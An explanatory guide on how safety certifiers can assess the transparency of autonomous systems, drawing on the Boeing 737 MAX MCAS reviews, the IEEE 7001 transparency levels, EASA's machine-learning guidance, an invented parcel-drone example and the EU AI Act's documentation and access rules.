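# How safety certifiers can assess the transparency of autonomous systems before deployment

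## What certifiers do and why they must understand the system

Safety certification is the procedure by which a public authority or an independent body decides whether people may use a product whose failure could injure or kill. Airliners need such approval before they may carry passengers, and drones, vehicles and robots often need it too. The deciding body is the certifier, the staff who examine the product are its assessors, and the company seeking approval is the applicant. An autonomous system, which can make its own decisions in response to what it senses, is harder to assess because the assessors must judge those decisions before the system makes them. They therefore depend on transparency, which means honest information about what causes the system's behaviour, in a form they can use. The official reviews of the Boeing 737 MAX airliner document in detail a case in which a certifier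 lacked such information.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the 737 MAX in March 2017. Boeing had given the plane larger engines and mounted them further forward and higher than on earlier 737s, which changed how it handled. According to the FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022), Boeing added a software function, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), to keep the handling consistent with the older models. When a sensor near the nose indicated that the plane was meeting the oncoming air at too steep an angle, MCAS moved the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. It relied on one such sensor at a time. On Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019, the sensor readings were falsely high, MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly, and both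 planes crashed, killing 346 people.

MCAS used set thresholds and limits and did not learn from data, so anyone with the full specification could have worked out what it would do. It remained opaque to the FAA because Boeing's disclosure was incomplete, the FAA's offices communicated poorly with each other, and the agency had limited involvement in the work.

The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by a team from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities, found that the FAA was "not completely unaware" of MCAS, but that information about it reached disconnected groups in fragments. Technical staff could not have learned from the documents Boeing submitted how MCAS was built, which signals it used or how far it could move the stabilizer.

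In March 2016, during certification, Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds and raised its limit from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees of stabilizer movement, because test pilots had found that the plane handled badly near a stall at low speed. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), about three hours after Boeing's programme leaders approved the redesign, the company's chief technical pilot for the 737 asked an FAA official for permission to delete MCAS from the pilots' operations manual. The official, unaware of the redesign, agreed. The committee could not determine whether the pilot knew about it either.

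Boeing says it told the FAA and foreign regulators many times that the design had changed, and that FAA personnel observed the expanded function on test flights. This is compatible with the reviewers' findings. The Los Angeles Times' *Boeing failed to fully disclose key changes to 737 Max, report finds* (2020), which covered an inspector general's inquiry, reports that FAA flight-test staff knew of the change but key certification engineers did not. Boeing had not updated the certification plans or the preliminary safety assessment, so the engineers who relied on those documents were reading about an earlier version of the function. Several of them first received a full picture of MCAS in January 2019, after the first crash, according to The Columbian's *Inspector General report details how Boeing played down MCAS*.

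Some of Boeing's silence was deliberate. In 2013 a group of its employees, worried that calling MCAS new would bring "greater certification and training impact", agreed to describe it outside the company as an addition to the existing speed trim system. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure accepts that this description was technically accurate, but concludes that it helped to obscure a function new to commercial aircraft. Boeing also knew that in a 2012 simulator session one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted activation and judged the result catastrophic. It never told the FAA, because no specific rule required it to. The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report and are much harsher about Boeing than the technical reviewers are, but both groups agree on what the FAA's engineers lacked.

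The Joint Authorities Technical Review thought fuller knowledge would likely have changed the outcome. Its members believed that a fully informed FAA would have required an issue paper, the document in which the agency and an applicant settle how to treat an unusual feature. They thought this paper would probably have revealed that the stabilizer could overpower the elevator, the surface pilots use to raise the nose. The certification produced 88 issue papers, but none was specifically about MCAS.

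The Department of Transportation's inspector general, whose office audits the FAA, concluded in 2021 that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process but that the FAA still had a "significant misunderstanding" of MCAS. Requirements in legislation passed after the crashes delayed approval of the smallest MAX, the MAX 7, until August 2026, according to AFP's *US regulators grant long-awaited Boeing 737 MAX 7 certificate* (2026). *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the MAX 10 followed in October.

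### Who takes part, and what a certificate asserts

The applicant designs the system, shows that it complies with the rules and is responsible for its safety. The certifier decides which rules apply and whether the applicant has met them. It issues a certificate to assert that a particular design meets a particular list of requirements. For the 737 MAX, that list combined rules from 1967, when the FAA first certified a 737, with rules from the decades since.

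Certifying that a system complies with regulations is a narrower claim than saying it is safe. Christopher Hart, who chaired the Joint Authorities Technical Review, wrote in its cover letter that as systems grow more complex, regulations become less likely to cover every scenario, so complying with all of them does not necessarily ensure safety. The FAA's draft review after the Lion Air crash found gaps in what Boeing had supplied but no "noncompliances". An assessor who only checks compliance can therefore approve a system without understanding it.

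A certifier rarely has enough staff to examine everything, so it relies on other assessors, who should be independent of the people who designed the system. The FAA delegates much of this work to manufacturers' employees, who act on the FAA's behalf. By November 2016 it had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans for the 737 MAX to Boeing. Boeing's unit for such work had about 1,500 people, and the FAA office that oversaw it had 45, including 24 engineers. The joint review found signs of undue pressure on the Boeing employees doing this work, though it did not object to delegation itself, which most aviation authorities practise. Even without such pressure, a delegate may understand the system very well while the certifier, who answers for the decision, does not.

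After an accident, investigators need to reconstruct what the system did and why. *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021), which describes a draft transparency standard of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), recommends that autonomous systems carry a recorder like an aircraft's "black box" for this purpose. The certifier can make such a recorder a condition of approval, so that even the first accident leaves a record.

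The evidence that passes between these parties comes from verification, which checks that a system meets its specification, and validation, which checks that the specification suits the intended use. Winfield and colleagues phrase these checks as the questions "is this system right?" and "is this the right system?"

MCAS had failures of both kinds. The dives in the two crashes violated Boeing's own internal requirements for the function, which is a matter for verification. The validation failure lay in an assumption about pilots. Boeing took it that a pilot would recognise and counter a false activation within 4 seconds. At the MCAS rate of 0.27 degrees per second the stabilizer would by then have moved

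0.27 × 4 = 1.08 degrees,

which a pilot should be able to overcome. The figure of 4 seconds came from FAA guidance for test pilots, who know which malfunction is coming, and the Joint Authorities Technical Review found no studies that supported it. At the same rate the redesigned function reaches its full 2.5 degrees in a little over 9 seconds, which is less time than Boeing's test pilot had needed in the simulator. No amount of testing against the specification would have exposed this, because the error was in the specification's picture of the pilot.

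### The parts of an autonomous system

An autonomous system can be divided into four parts. Sensors collect measurements. A second part uses them to judge the situation, for example whether there is an obstacle ahead. A third chooses an action, and a fourth, the control part, carries it out by moving motors or surfaces. In MCAS, an angle sensor supplied the measurement, and the software compared it with a threshold, chose to lower the nose and sent a command to the stabilizer. The fault began in the sensor, and no later part was designed to check its readings.

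Developers most often use learning for the second part, judging the situation. Rules for recognising a person in a photograph are very hard to write, and it is much easier to collect photographs and train a program on them. The use cases in the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) concept paper on machine learning include judgements of this kind, such as visual guidance for landing, detecting damage in X-ray images and predicting climb and descent rates. Learned components can also choose actions, but many designs leave that choice to written rules and the control part to conventional software.

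The example drone, an invented parcel drone, has this common arrangement. All its numbers are invented as well. The drone delivers to private gardens by day, without rain and in wind below 8 metres per second; these conditions are its operational design domain. It works as follows:

- **Sensing.** A camera photographs the landing site from a height of 20 metres.
- **Judging.** A neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on numerical weights set by training, turns each image into a score between 0 and 1. A higher score means that the site is more likely to be clear.
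- **Choosing.** If the battery is below 25 per cent, the drone diverts to a prepared pad. Otherwise it lands as soon as five images in a row have scored at least 0.95. Until then it holds its position, and after 30 seconds of holding it diverts.
- **Control.** A conventional flight controller flies the chosen manoeuvre.

### Why a learned component breaks the trace

In conventional certification, the applicant writes down what the whole system must do, derives more detailed requirements for each part, writes software to meet them and tests the software against them. The example drone's battery rule starts from the requirement that the drone must always keep enough energy to reach a safe landing place. The developers derive a more detailed requirement to divert below 25 per cent, write a line of code to meet it, and test that the drone diverts when the battery falls to 24 per cent. An assessor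 can trace each requirement down to the code and tests to check that the developers have left nothing out, and trace the code back up to check that all of it serves a requirement.

To meet the requirement that the drone must not land on a person, the developers gather 100,000 labelled images (again an invented number) and run a training procedure that adjusts the network's weights until its scores agree with the labels. The assessor can trace the requirement to the network but no further, because no line of code corresponds to "person" and no one has written down whether a child half hidden by a parasol counts as one. The network has learned some regularity in the images, which may be the right one or may be that the clear gardens in the collection mostly had short grass. Tests show how the network scores the test images, but the assessor still has to judge what those scores imply for a garden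 outside both the training and test images.

EASA makes the same distinction. It keeps the requirements-based approach for the system as a whole, but accepts that existing methods need significant changes for the design layers that rely on learning. For those layers, it uses an approach called learning assurance, which focuses on data quality and performance on unseen cases.

A system built on written rules can also lack a usable trace. The FAA's draft review after the Lion Air crash found that Boeing's documents on MCAS lacked traceability and clarity, and that an independent reviewer could not have understood the full function from the safety assessment. Better documents would have fixed that problem, but they would not make the drone's network traceable, because it contains no written rule to document.

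### Transparency and explainability

The draft of what is now the IEEE 7001 standard defines transparency as the transfer of honest information, relevant to the causes of a system's behaviour, from the system or its designers to a stakeholder in a form meaningful to that stakeholder. Winfield and colleagues stress the word "honest", which rules out false and deceptive information. The draft distinguishes five groups of stakeholders, including safety certifiers, and grades transparency for each group on a scale from 0 to 5. It uses "explainability" more narrowly, for how far non-experts can access the system's internal state and decision-making.

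EASA defines explainability as the capability to give people understandable, reliable and relevant information, with suitable detail and timing, on how a machine-learning application produces its results. According to EASA, certification authorities, developers and safety investigators need explanations that give a very detailed view of the system's inner workings, while end users such as pilots need explanations that help them in flight.

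The two documents thus use "explainability" differently. In the IEEE draft, explainability concerns lay people and certifiers need transparency, whereas in EASA's paper certifiers need explainability. If the maker of the example drone states that its product "meets the explainability requirements", assessors should ask which sense it means. In the IEEE sense, a message on the customer's phone, "landing delayed, garden not clear", might largely meet the requirements. In EASA's sense, the assessors could expect an account of how the network arrives at its scores.

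The IEEE draft applies to autonomous systems whether or not they learn, and it counts the information designers pass on. EASA's definition is limited to machine learning, so it would not cover a function like MCAS. The broader term is more useful to a certifier because an applicant can withhold facts about any kind of system.

### Three questions for the assessor

An assessor can ask three questions about every piece of information on a system, and a good answer to one does not answer the others.

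*Was it disclosed?* The FAA never received the ten-second simulator result. For the example drone, the assessors would ask whether they have the results of the failed landing tests as well as the successful ones.

Certifiers need to know whether the description they receive is true of the current system. Boeing's certification plans described MCAS as it was before its redesign. Similarly, the drone's maker might hand over an accurate description of last month's network after training a new one. An explanation of a learned component is harder to check, because it can be plausible and given in good faith but still misstate what drives the output.

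Parts of the FAA held correct facts about MCAS that no one had put together. An assessor may likewise have the drone's complete and accurate rules but not understand them well enough to predict what it will do. One test is to ask what happens if a dog runs into the garden after the drone has descended to 5 metres. The rules given above don't answer this because they cover only the decision to begin landing. An assessor who has understood them will notice the gap and go back to the applicant.

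## Deciding how much transparency to require

An assessor can fill a gap in an applicant's account only if the applicant has to answer questions about it. The certifier therefore needs to decide what information to require, ideally before the applicant finishes the design. If it requires too little, it may lack information it needs, as the FAA did with MCAS, but if it requires everything, its staff may not have time to read it all. Two schemes help to set the amount. The IEEE 7001 standard grades how much information a developer makes available, and EASA's guidance on machine learning grades how much evidence an applicant must produce.

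### The levels of IEEE 7001

IEEE (2022) published the standard in March 2022, the year after Winfield and colleagues described the draft. Winfield chaired the working group that wrote the standard. According to IEEE, it applies to any autonomous system that could cause harm, from vehicles and care robots to chatbots, and covers the data used to train them. It sets requirements that developers must be able to show they have met, but gives no advice on how to design a transparent system.

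The standard grades transparency for five audiences: users, the general public and bystanders, certification agencies, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. Each audience has its own scale because they need different information and because openness can conflict with security and privacy. For example, a company may give a certifier source code that it would never publish.

Level 0 means no transparency, and level 5 means the most that is achievable. Each level from 1 upwards sets a requirement, and the assessor decides only whether the system demonstrably meets it. For example, to reach level 2 for accident investigators, a robot must log its sensor inputs, its users' commands and the outputs to its motors, all with dates and times. A robot that logs everything except the commands does not reach level 2.

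The working group set level 1 at what a well-designed system of the time would normally offer. It made the higher levels progressively harder, and deliberately went beyond existing practice in order to change it. For certifiers, the 2021 account of the draft gives these levels:

| Level | What the certifier can obtain |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing |
| 1 | Documents showing how the developer verified and validated the system, with at least a technical specification |
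| 2 | Descriptions of the system and its validation, alongside certification against relevant safety standards |
| 3 | In addition, a high-level model of the system, such as a simulation |
| 4 and 5 | Possibly the source code and everything needed to repeat the verification and validation; for systems that learn, also what the training data contain and where they came from |

Levels 1 and 2 differ only slightly in this account, and Winfield and colleagues do not divide the last row between levels 4 and 5. The wording may also have changed before publication. The draft did not define level 5 for users, but IEEE Standards Association's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy* describes five levels for every audience. A certifier who writes a level into a requirement should quote the published standard, which IEEE distributes for free.

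The scale for accident investigators is more detailed. At level 1 the robot carries a device that records its surroundings before and during an accident. Level 2 adds the log described above. At level 3 the log follows an open or industry standard and includes the robot's high-level decisions. Level 4 adds the reasons for those decisions, and level 5 adds tools from the designers for visualising the log. Each level includes the ones below it, so a robot at level 4 also meets levels 1 to 3. The levels for users are a manual, an interactive simulation, a function that answers "why did you just do that?" and one that answers "what would you do if…?". These are not cumulative, so a developer may offer the simulation instead of the manual.

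A system complies with the standard if it reaches level 1 for just one audience, so a drone with a good user manual but no documents for certifiers would comply. Winfield and colleagues themselves call a bare statement of compliance misleading and want developers to state the level for each audience. Certifiers should require developers to do so.

### Assessing an existing system and specifying a new one

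The standard can be used in two ways. In a system transparency assessment, the assessor grades an existing system. In a system transparency specification, the developer decides which transparency levels a future system must reach and gives reasons. Winfield and colleagues illustrate each use with an invented product.

They assessed RoboTED, a toy bear with cameras for eyes, motorised limbs, face recognition and a chatbot that runs on remote servers. An earlier study of its ethical risks had found that a child might become addicted to the bear or come to believe that it cares for them. The study also found that the bear kept no record that would help anyone investigate an accident, so for the transparency assessment they assumed that the designers had since added one. The bear reaches level 2 for certifiers because it has a certificate under the European safety standard for electric toys and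 certifiers can obtain descriptions of the system and its validation. It also reaches level 2 for users, investigators and lawyers. It reaches level 1 for the public because it announces that it is a robot when it wakes.

The result is less reassuring for certifiers than it looks, because a certificate for electric toys does not have to cover what a chatbot tells a child. The descriptions could also satisfy level 2 without explaining what the chatbot says.

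The specification concerns nextVac, a company that makes robot vacuum cleaners for homes and wants to sell a new line to hospitals and care homes. It visits these places, writes down the transparency levels it needs, drafts a product specification and checks the draft for ethical risks. It repeats these steps until the design is feasible and meets both sets of needs. The company chooses level 3 for certifiers. The robot must be certified against relevant standards, such as the one for industrial robots, and nextVac must supply a simulation and descriptions of the system and its validation.

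NextVac also records why it doesn't choose a higher transparency level for some audiences. Users do not need the question-answering functions, because the robot has only a few behaviours and signals them with lights and sounds. Investigators do not need a log of reasons, because the robot has few behaviours and will not learn. These explanations are useful to a certifier, who can dispute them. But the outline gives no reason for stopping at level 3 for certifiers, which is the choice a certifier would most want the company to justify.

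Certifiers need to specify the evidence they require early because a company cannot always produce it afterwards. The maker of the example drone, for instance, may never be able to trace its training images if it does not record their sources while collecting them. In a paper for a September conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) recommends early, non-binding technical discussions. It suggests that authorities ask applicants about the system's intended function, operating limits, human role, data sources, validation evidence and monitoring in use before discussing the approval route in detail.

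### EASA's two scales

EASA varies how much work an applicant must do to justify confidence in a learned component. Its March 2024 concept paper (Issue 2) lists objectives for the applicant, including describing the model's architecture, collecting data that match the operational design domain, and giving a numerical bound on how well the model will perform on unseen data. Two scales determine which objectives apply and how strictly.

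One scale, from EASA, classifies systems by the authority given to the AI. At level 1, a person makes every decision and carries out every action, while the AI augments the person's abilities (1A) or helps them choose a decision or action (1B). At level 2, the system can select and carry out actions itself, but a person oversees it throughout and can override it. EASA calls this cooperation at level 2A and collaboration at 2B, where the system can also present arguments for a particular outcome. A level 3 system has full authority to decide and act. A person monitors it remotely at level 3A, and nobody supervises it at 3B. EASA's wider plan for AI also has a level 0, for systems that gather and analyse information without a link to a decision.

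The other scale is the assurance level, which depends on how much harm a failure could do. For aircraft it runs from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, down to D, where the effects would be minor. EASA states for each objective, at each level, whether the applicant must meet it, must meet it with independence (someone other than the developer checks the work), or may choose whether to meet it.

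The scales are largely independent. A level 1A system that only highlights obstacles on a pilot's screen has no authority, but it could still be safety-critical if pilots rely on it to avoid a collision. An applicant who argues that "a human makes the final decision" has addressed the system's authority but still has to address the harm it could cause.

In Issue 2, EASA also limited how critical a learned component could be. For supervised learning, which trains a model on labelled examples, as with the drone's network, it would initially accept no items at assurance level A or B on aircraft, and none at the top two of the four levels for air traffic management software. For unsupervised learning, which uses unlabelled data, it would accept only the lowest level, D. EASA said it had little operational experience with its guidance, and that nobody had yet established an acceptable way for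 applicants to show compliance with some of the hardest objectives.

EASA also ruled out reducing the assurance level of items inside the learned component. In conventional design, engineers can sometimes justify developing two independent parts less rigorously because one can fail without causing harm. An applicant could not use that argument to reduce two networks inside the same component from level B to level C. EASA said it would revisit these limits as it gained experience.

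### The proposals of 2025 and 2026

Issue 2 was guidance for applicants, and EASA described it as neither definitive nor detailed. The agency moved towards binding rules on 10 November 2025 with Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07. According to EASA, the notice proposes detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the European Union's AI Act, a general law on AI that came into force in August 2024. The specifications would first support the areas of aviation identified in the act and could later extend to others.

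On 3 June 2026 the agency followed this with Proposed Issue 3 of the concept paper, which adds level 3 systems, including operations with no human user present, and further techniques such as reinforcement learning (EASA, 2026). The public could comment until 12 August. In its September conference paper, EASA still presented both documents as proposals and listed no second rule proposal among its recent work. Its consultation page also labels the concept paper "Proposed Issue 3". Applicants should therefore treat the 2024 limits as a record of what EASA would accept then, and ask the agency which limits apply to their own project.

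The September paper states the principle behind the grading more broadly than Issue 2 did. EASA wants the assurance effort to match both the safety risk and the degree of reliance on the AI. In EASA's example, an aviation organisation that uses an AI tool in its work may not have to qualify the tool (formally show that it is reliable enough for the task) if someone fully and independently verifies its output. If people rely on the output without such a check, the organisation should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk. By the same reasoning, the drone's maker would need less evidence about its network if a person examined every photograph before the drone landed.

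Some applicants will argue that their system should face lighter requirements because it has a net safety benefit, meaning that it prevents more harm than it causes. In the same paper EASA accepts that some AI applications have a demonstrable safety benefit, including improvements that conventional methods could not achieve. But it does not offer to accept less evidence in return, and it insists that introducing AI "cannot lower safety expectations". The stated aim of the 2025 rule proposal is also to maintain the current level of safety.

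A certifier can reasonably count a proven safety benefit when it decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, but it should not require less disclosure because of an unproven one. Suppose that in a million deliveries a person would be standing on the landing site 100 times, and that the drone's maker says its network detects 95 of them (all these numbers are invented). Compared with a drone that lands without checking for people, this one would prevent 95 dangerous landings and miss 5. That is a large benefit, but assessors can only believe the detection rate if they know which people the network was tested on and whether they resembled people in real gardens. If the certifier required less disclosure because of the claimed benefit, the applicant could leave out the evidence needed to prove it.

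### Combining the two schemes

IEEE 7001 defines levels of transparency but gives no rule for choosing among them. Winfield and colleagues leave the choice to an ethical risk assessment, for which they recommend BS 8611, a British standard on robots. They expect safety-critical systems to need higher levels than others but don't say how much higher. EASA links the depth of evidence to the possible harm, but only for machine learning in aviation.

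A certifier can use the schemes together. The safety assessment establishes how much harm a failure could do and how much authority the system has. The certifier then chooses the IEEE level that would let its assessors check the parts on which safety depends. No fixed rule converts an assurance level into a transparency level, so the certifier has to explain its choice, including why it did not require the next level up.

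### Two objections to grading transparency

A developer can meet the requirements for a level without anyone understanding the system. The test checks that a document or simulation exists, which may prove little, as the case of the toy bear illustrates. The standard's definition of transparency provides some protection, because it requires information to be honest and in a form meaningful to its audience. A certifier could therefore reject a specification that its engineers can't understand. But whether a specification is understandable depends on who reads it. *AI Watch* (Soler Garrido, Tolan and colleagues, 2023), a study for the European Commission of how IEEE standards might support the AI Act, recommends that European standards specify the skills people need to use each method. EASA similarly wants authorities to ask what expertise they need themselves and what they should leave to independent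 assessors.

Winfield and colleagues, who drafted the IEEE standard, ask whether a system is transparent if people can inspect all its parts but cannot understand the resulting behaviour, as may happen with a neural network. They leave the question open. They also cite research in which tools for explaining a model made people over-confident in it, so more disclosure might even leave assessors worse off. Certifiers should therefore require a system to meet a transparency level before they begin examining it, and test separately how well they understand it.

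The other objection is that the upper levels may require techniques that do not exist for learned components. Soler Garrido and colleagues examined the October 2021 draft and found that some of the highest levels require explanations of decisions that may be hard to achieve in practice, or depend on experimental research methods. They considered the more basic levels better suited to supporting the law because the European Commission had asked for established and robust methods. The drafters concede much of this, saying that the higher levels of verification and validation for systems that learn are still being researched.

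They reply that an assessment is especially valuable when a learned component falls short, because it exposes the gap. This is convincing when the purpose is to find out how transparent a system is, but less so when a given level of transparency is a condition of approval. A certifier who requires the impossible must either reject every applicant or grant exemptions, which hide the gap again unless another requirement replaces the waived one. The judgements also date from 2021 and 2023, so assessors should find out what is feasible now before accepting that something cannot be done.

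EASA's concept paper requires an applicant who cannot fully meet the objectives for explaining a learned component or assuring its training to consider whether the remaining risk calls for an additional layer of protection. This could be a runtime monitor that checks the component's output and switches to a conventional backup when something is wrong. The need for this protection grows with the AI's authority and the criticality of its function. It cannot replace a safety assessment, because the applicant needs the assessment to know what the monitor should protect against.

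### The level for the example drone

The hazard that matters most for the drone's network is that it scores a site as clear when a person is there, and the drone lands on them. How much harm this would do depends on the drone. Suppose that it weighs 4 kilograms, has guards around its propellers and descends at 1.5 metres per second (again, all invented). It would then strike with an energy of

½ × 4 × 1.5² = 4.5 joules.

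If the flight controller failed and the drone fell from 20 metres, the energy, ignoring air resistance, would be

4 × 9.8 × 20 = 784 joules,

or about 170 times as much. The assessors conclude that a controlled landing on a person could injure but would be unlikely to kill, and assume assurance level C for the network. For the flight controller, whose failure could kill someone, they assume level B.

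If the assessors assumed instead that the drone could kill a baby lying on a blanket, the network would also move to level B, which EASA's 2024 limits ruled out. The drone lands with nobody supervising it, so its authority makes it a level 3B system. Issue 2 covered only levels 1 and 2, so this drone would have been outside its scope even with a network at level C.

The assessors need at least level 3 on the IEEE scale for certifiers. At level 2 they would have descriptions of the drone and its validation, but could not try anything out. With the simulation required at level 3, they could enter a sequence of scores such as 0.97, 0.96, 0.94, 0.98 and check that the third score resets the count towards five. They could also see what the drone does when a dog runs into the garden during the descent, which its written rules don't specify.

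Assessors need more than a simulation to judge the network. A simulation in which they type in the scores tests only the rules that use those scores, and one that runs the network on artificial images may reveal little about how it performs in real gardens. Suppose that only 200 of the 100,000 training images show a person lying down. The simulation would give the assessors no reason to suspect this, yet sunbathers are among the people the drone is most likely to land on. The assessors also need the record of what the images contain and where they came from, as well as the materials to repeat the tests, which Winfield and colleagues place among the higher levels of transparency.

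The rules and the flight controller do not need a higher transparency level, because conventional certification already lets assessors trace the requirements for both down to the code. The certifier therefore requires level 3 for the whole drone and adds the two further items for the network. It names those items explicitly to avoid disputes over whether they belong to level 4 or 5.

For the other audiences, a specification based on the draft's definitions might look like this:

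| Audience | Level | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 1 | Customers mainly need a manual that explains how to keep the landing site clear |
| Public and bystanders | 2 | The camera photographs private gardens, so neighbours should be able to see where it is and find out what the company stores |
| Accident investigators | 4 | The log must contain the reasons for each decision to land, hold or divert |
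| Lawyers and expert witnesses | 2 | The company has to assess the ethical risks anyway in order to choose these levels, and can make the assessment available |

The drone's level for investigators is higher than the one nextVac chose for its cleaning robot, although both machines have few behaviours. If the drone lands on someone, a level 3 log would show that it decided to land. Investigators would also need the last five scores and the battery reading to tell whether the network had misjudged the garden or the software had applied the landing rule wrongly.

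## Obtaining the evidence and tracing the safety argument

Once the certifier has chosen a level of transparency, its assessors must list the material the applicant has to provide to meet it. They must then determine whether that material supports the applicant's claim that the system is safe enough for its stated use. Applicants often present this claim as a safety case, which is a structured argument backed by evidence.

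### What to request

Assessors can keep an evidence request manageable by tying each item to a claim they need to check. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) gives the example of a claim that an image classifier stays accurate when its images contain a certain amount of noise. The auditor can add that much noise to the test images and measure the accuracy. The table below lists evidence roughly in order, from what applicants provide most readily to what demands the most of them.

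| Evidence | Request to the maker of the example drone |
|---|---|
| Specification and test reports | The landing rules, the performance the network should reach, and every report on landing tests, including failed ones |
| Training-data provenance | Where, when and how the company took the images, who labelled them, and which ones it discarded |
| A simulator or a system to query | A simulation that accepts the assessors' own scores, and a copy of the network that accepts their own images |
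| Logs | The raw records of training runs, tests and trial flights |
| Source code and model parameters | The code for the landing rules, and the network's weights |
| The means to rerun tests | The test images and labels, the test software, and the exact version of everything used |

The specification and test reports show what the company intended and what it believes it found. Assessors can use them to spot gaps in the rules, such as the one about the dog, but these documents contain only what the company chose to write down.

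Provenance records show what the network had little chance to learn. The drone's records would show that few training images included sunbathers, which would not be visible from a single detection rate for all people.

A simulator or a working copy gives assessors their first results that the applicant did not select. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) considers such results the most conclusive evidence, because an auditor can attribute them definitively to the system. For instance, a simulator running the current MCAS software would have shown the FAA the redesign that Boeing's certification plans left out. This advantage disappears if the simulator or copy differs from the product, so assessors should confirm that it matches.

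Logs can record events that a report leaves out. If the drone's maker reports on 40 trial flights but the logs contain 46 (hypothetical figures), the assessors should ask about the other six. Logs also contain the individual results behind an average.

Access to the source code lets assessors read instructions that no test has triggered, such as those the drone follows if its camera fails. The weights let them calculate how the network turns an image into a score and search systematically for images that it scores wrongly.

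Assessors can rerun the applicant's tests to find out whether the reported results come from the model awaiting approval. They can compare digital fingerprints, short codes calculated from the contents of a file, to check that the applicant tested the same weights it plans to ship. If the fingerprints match but the results do not, the documents omit something about how the applicant ran the test.

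An assessor may have one kind of access without another. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), on outside assessment of leading AI companies, distinguishes black-box access, which allows only queries, from white-box access, which adds the weights and internal calculations. Outside-the-box access, which covers things such as source code, training data and internal test results, is separate from both. An assessor could therefore have every training image but no way to run the network on a new one. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) defines access by what investigators can obtain, whatever their institutional role, so a certifier with wide legal powers has only black-box access if it has received only a login for sending queries.

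### What assessors miss if they can only send queries

In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) surveyed research on what auditors can find with each kind of access and concluded that white-box and outside-the-box access allow much more scrutiny than queries alone. Three of them worked for Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models and would benefit from wider access, but the paper's main arguments do not depend on trusting them.

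One argument is that a system has far too many possible inputs to try, so auditors have to guess which ones matter. Suppose that 0.2 per cent of garden photographs show a sunbather, and that assessors query the drone's network with 500 photographs chosen at random (again, all invented). The chance that none of the 500 shows a sunbather is

0.998⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37.

More than a third of such audits would never test the case. Assessors who think of sunbathers can add photographs of them, but this does not help with failures nobody has thought of.

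Queries also reveal only the combined behaviour of a system's parts. If the drone had a filter that rejected blurred images before the network scored them, assessors could not tell whether the filter or the network had caught a dangerous image. A developer who knows the test questions can also adjust the system's answers to them without repairing the underlying flaw.

Assessors who have the weights can calculate the gradient, which shows how the network's score would change if each pixel became slightly lighter or darker. They can then alter the pixels that affect the score most, and repeat until the network scores an occupied garden as clear. According to Casper and colleagues, this finds weaknesses in vision systems much more effectively than unguided searching. Assessors without the weights can partly make up for this by developing such images on a similar, openly available model and then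 trying them on the applicant's. The same survey discusses methods for analysing a network's inner workings, but describes them as imperfect and hard to apply thoroughly to large models.

Cen and Alur agree that queries are not always enough, because queries cannot show what the developers intended or whether they followed good practice. But Cen and Alur think full access to the development process is often unnecessary, because auditors who must examine many systems cannot design a separate audit for each. Query-based audits are cheaper, do not expose the model's inner workings, and still work after the developer changes its training method.

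These are good reasons for a regulator that checks thousands of products. A certifier examines one design at a time, before anyone may use it, so it can tailor the examination and needs the extra access more. Cost still matters, because an authority can do little with the weights unless it employs someone who can analyse them.

To decide how much access is enough, Cen and Alur propose treating an audit as a statistical hypothesis test. The auditor starts from a presumption, and whoever wants to overturn it has to supply the evidence. The auditor also sets the acceptable rate of wrong conclusions in advance, which determines how much evidence the test needs. The certifier should presume that the example drone is not safe enough, so that missing evidence counts against the applicant. If testing the drone through queries alone would require an impractical number of photographs, the certifier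 has a reason to ask for more access.

*Frontier AI Auditing* reports that outside assessors of the most advanced AI models often get only black-box access, at the developer's discretion. A certifier has more leverage because the applicant cannot sell its product without approval.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act puts part of such a request into law. For systems that the act classes as high-risk, the European Commission's *Annex IV* page sets out the technical documentation that the company must prepare. It includes:

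- the system's purpose and version, its architecture and general logic, and the main design choices, with the reasons and assumptions behind them;
- where the training data came from, and how the company selected, labelled and cleaned them;
- the test procedures and measures, the test logs, and all test reports, dated and signed by the people responsible;
- the system's limits and foreseeable unintended outcomes, and the arrangements for managing risk, human oversight and monitoring in use.

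The duty to state assumptions could have exposed Boeing's belief that pilots would react within 4 seconds. The duty to supply all test reports would have covered the simulator session that Boeing never disclosed, if someone had written a report on it. Annex IV does not require the company to include the training images or the weights themselves. Assessors can find a more detailed checklist in *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues, 2023), which is written for both developers and assessors and has a section on auditability.

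Another part of the act sets out when notified bodies, the independent assessors it recognises, can access data and models. According to the European Commission's *Annex VII* page, a notified body gets full access to the training, validation and test data where this is relevant and necessary for its work, remotely if appropriate. It may demand more evidence or further tests, and it must carry out adequate tests itself if the company's do not satisfy it. It can obtain the trained model and its parameters only if it needs them to assess conformity, has exhausted all other reasonable means, and gives reasons for its request.

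The law thus allows access to the weights only as a last resort, although Casper and colleagues consider it among the most valuable kinds of access. Assessors who expect to need the weights should record every other method they try and why it was not enough. They can also cite research on black-box audits to justify their request, for example by explaining that no practical number of queries would rule out a rare failure.

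Annex VII does not mention source code. Article 74(13) of the act, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, gives access to source code under similar conditions, but only to market surveillance authorities, which police products on the market.

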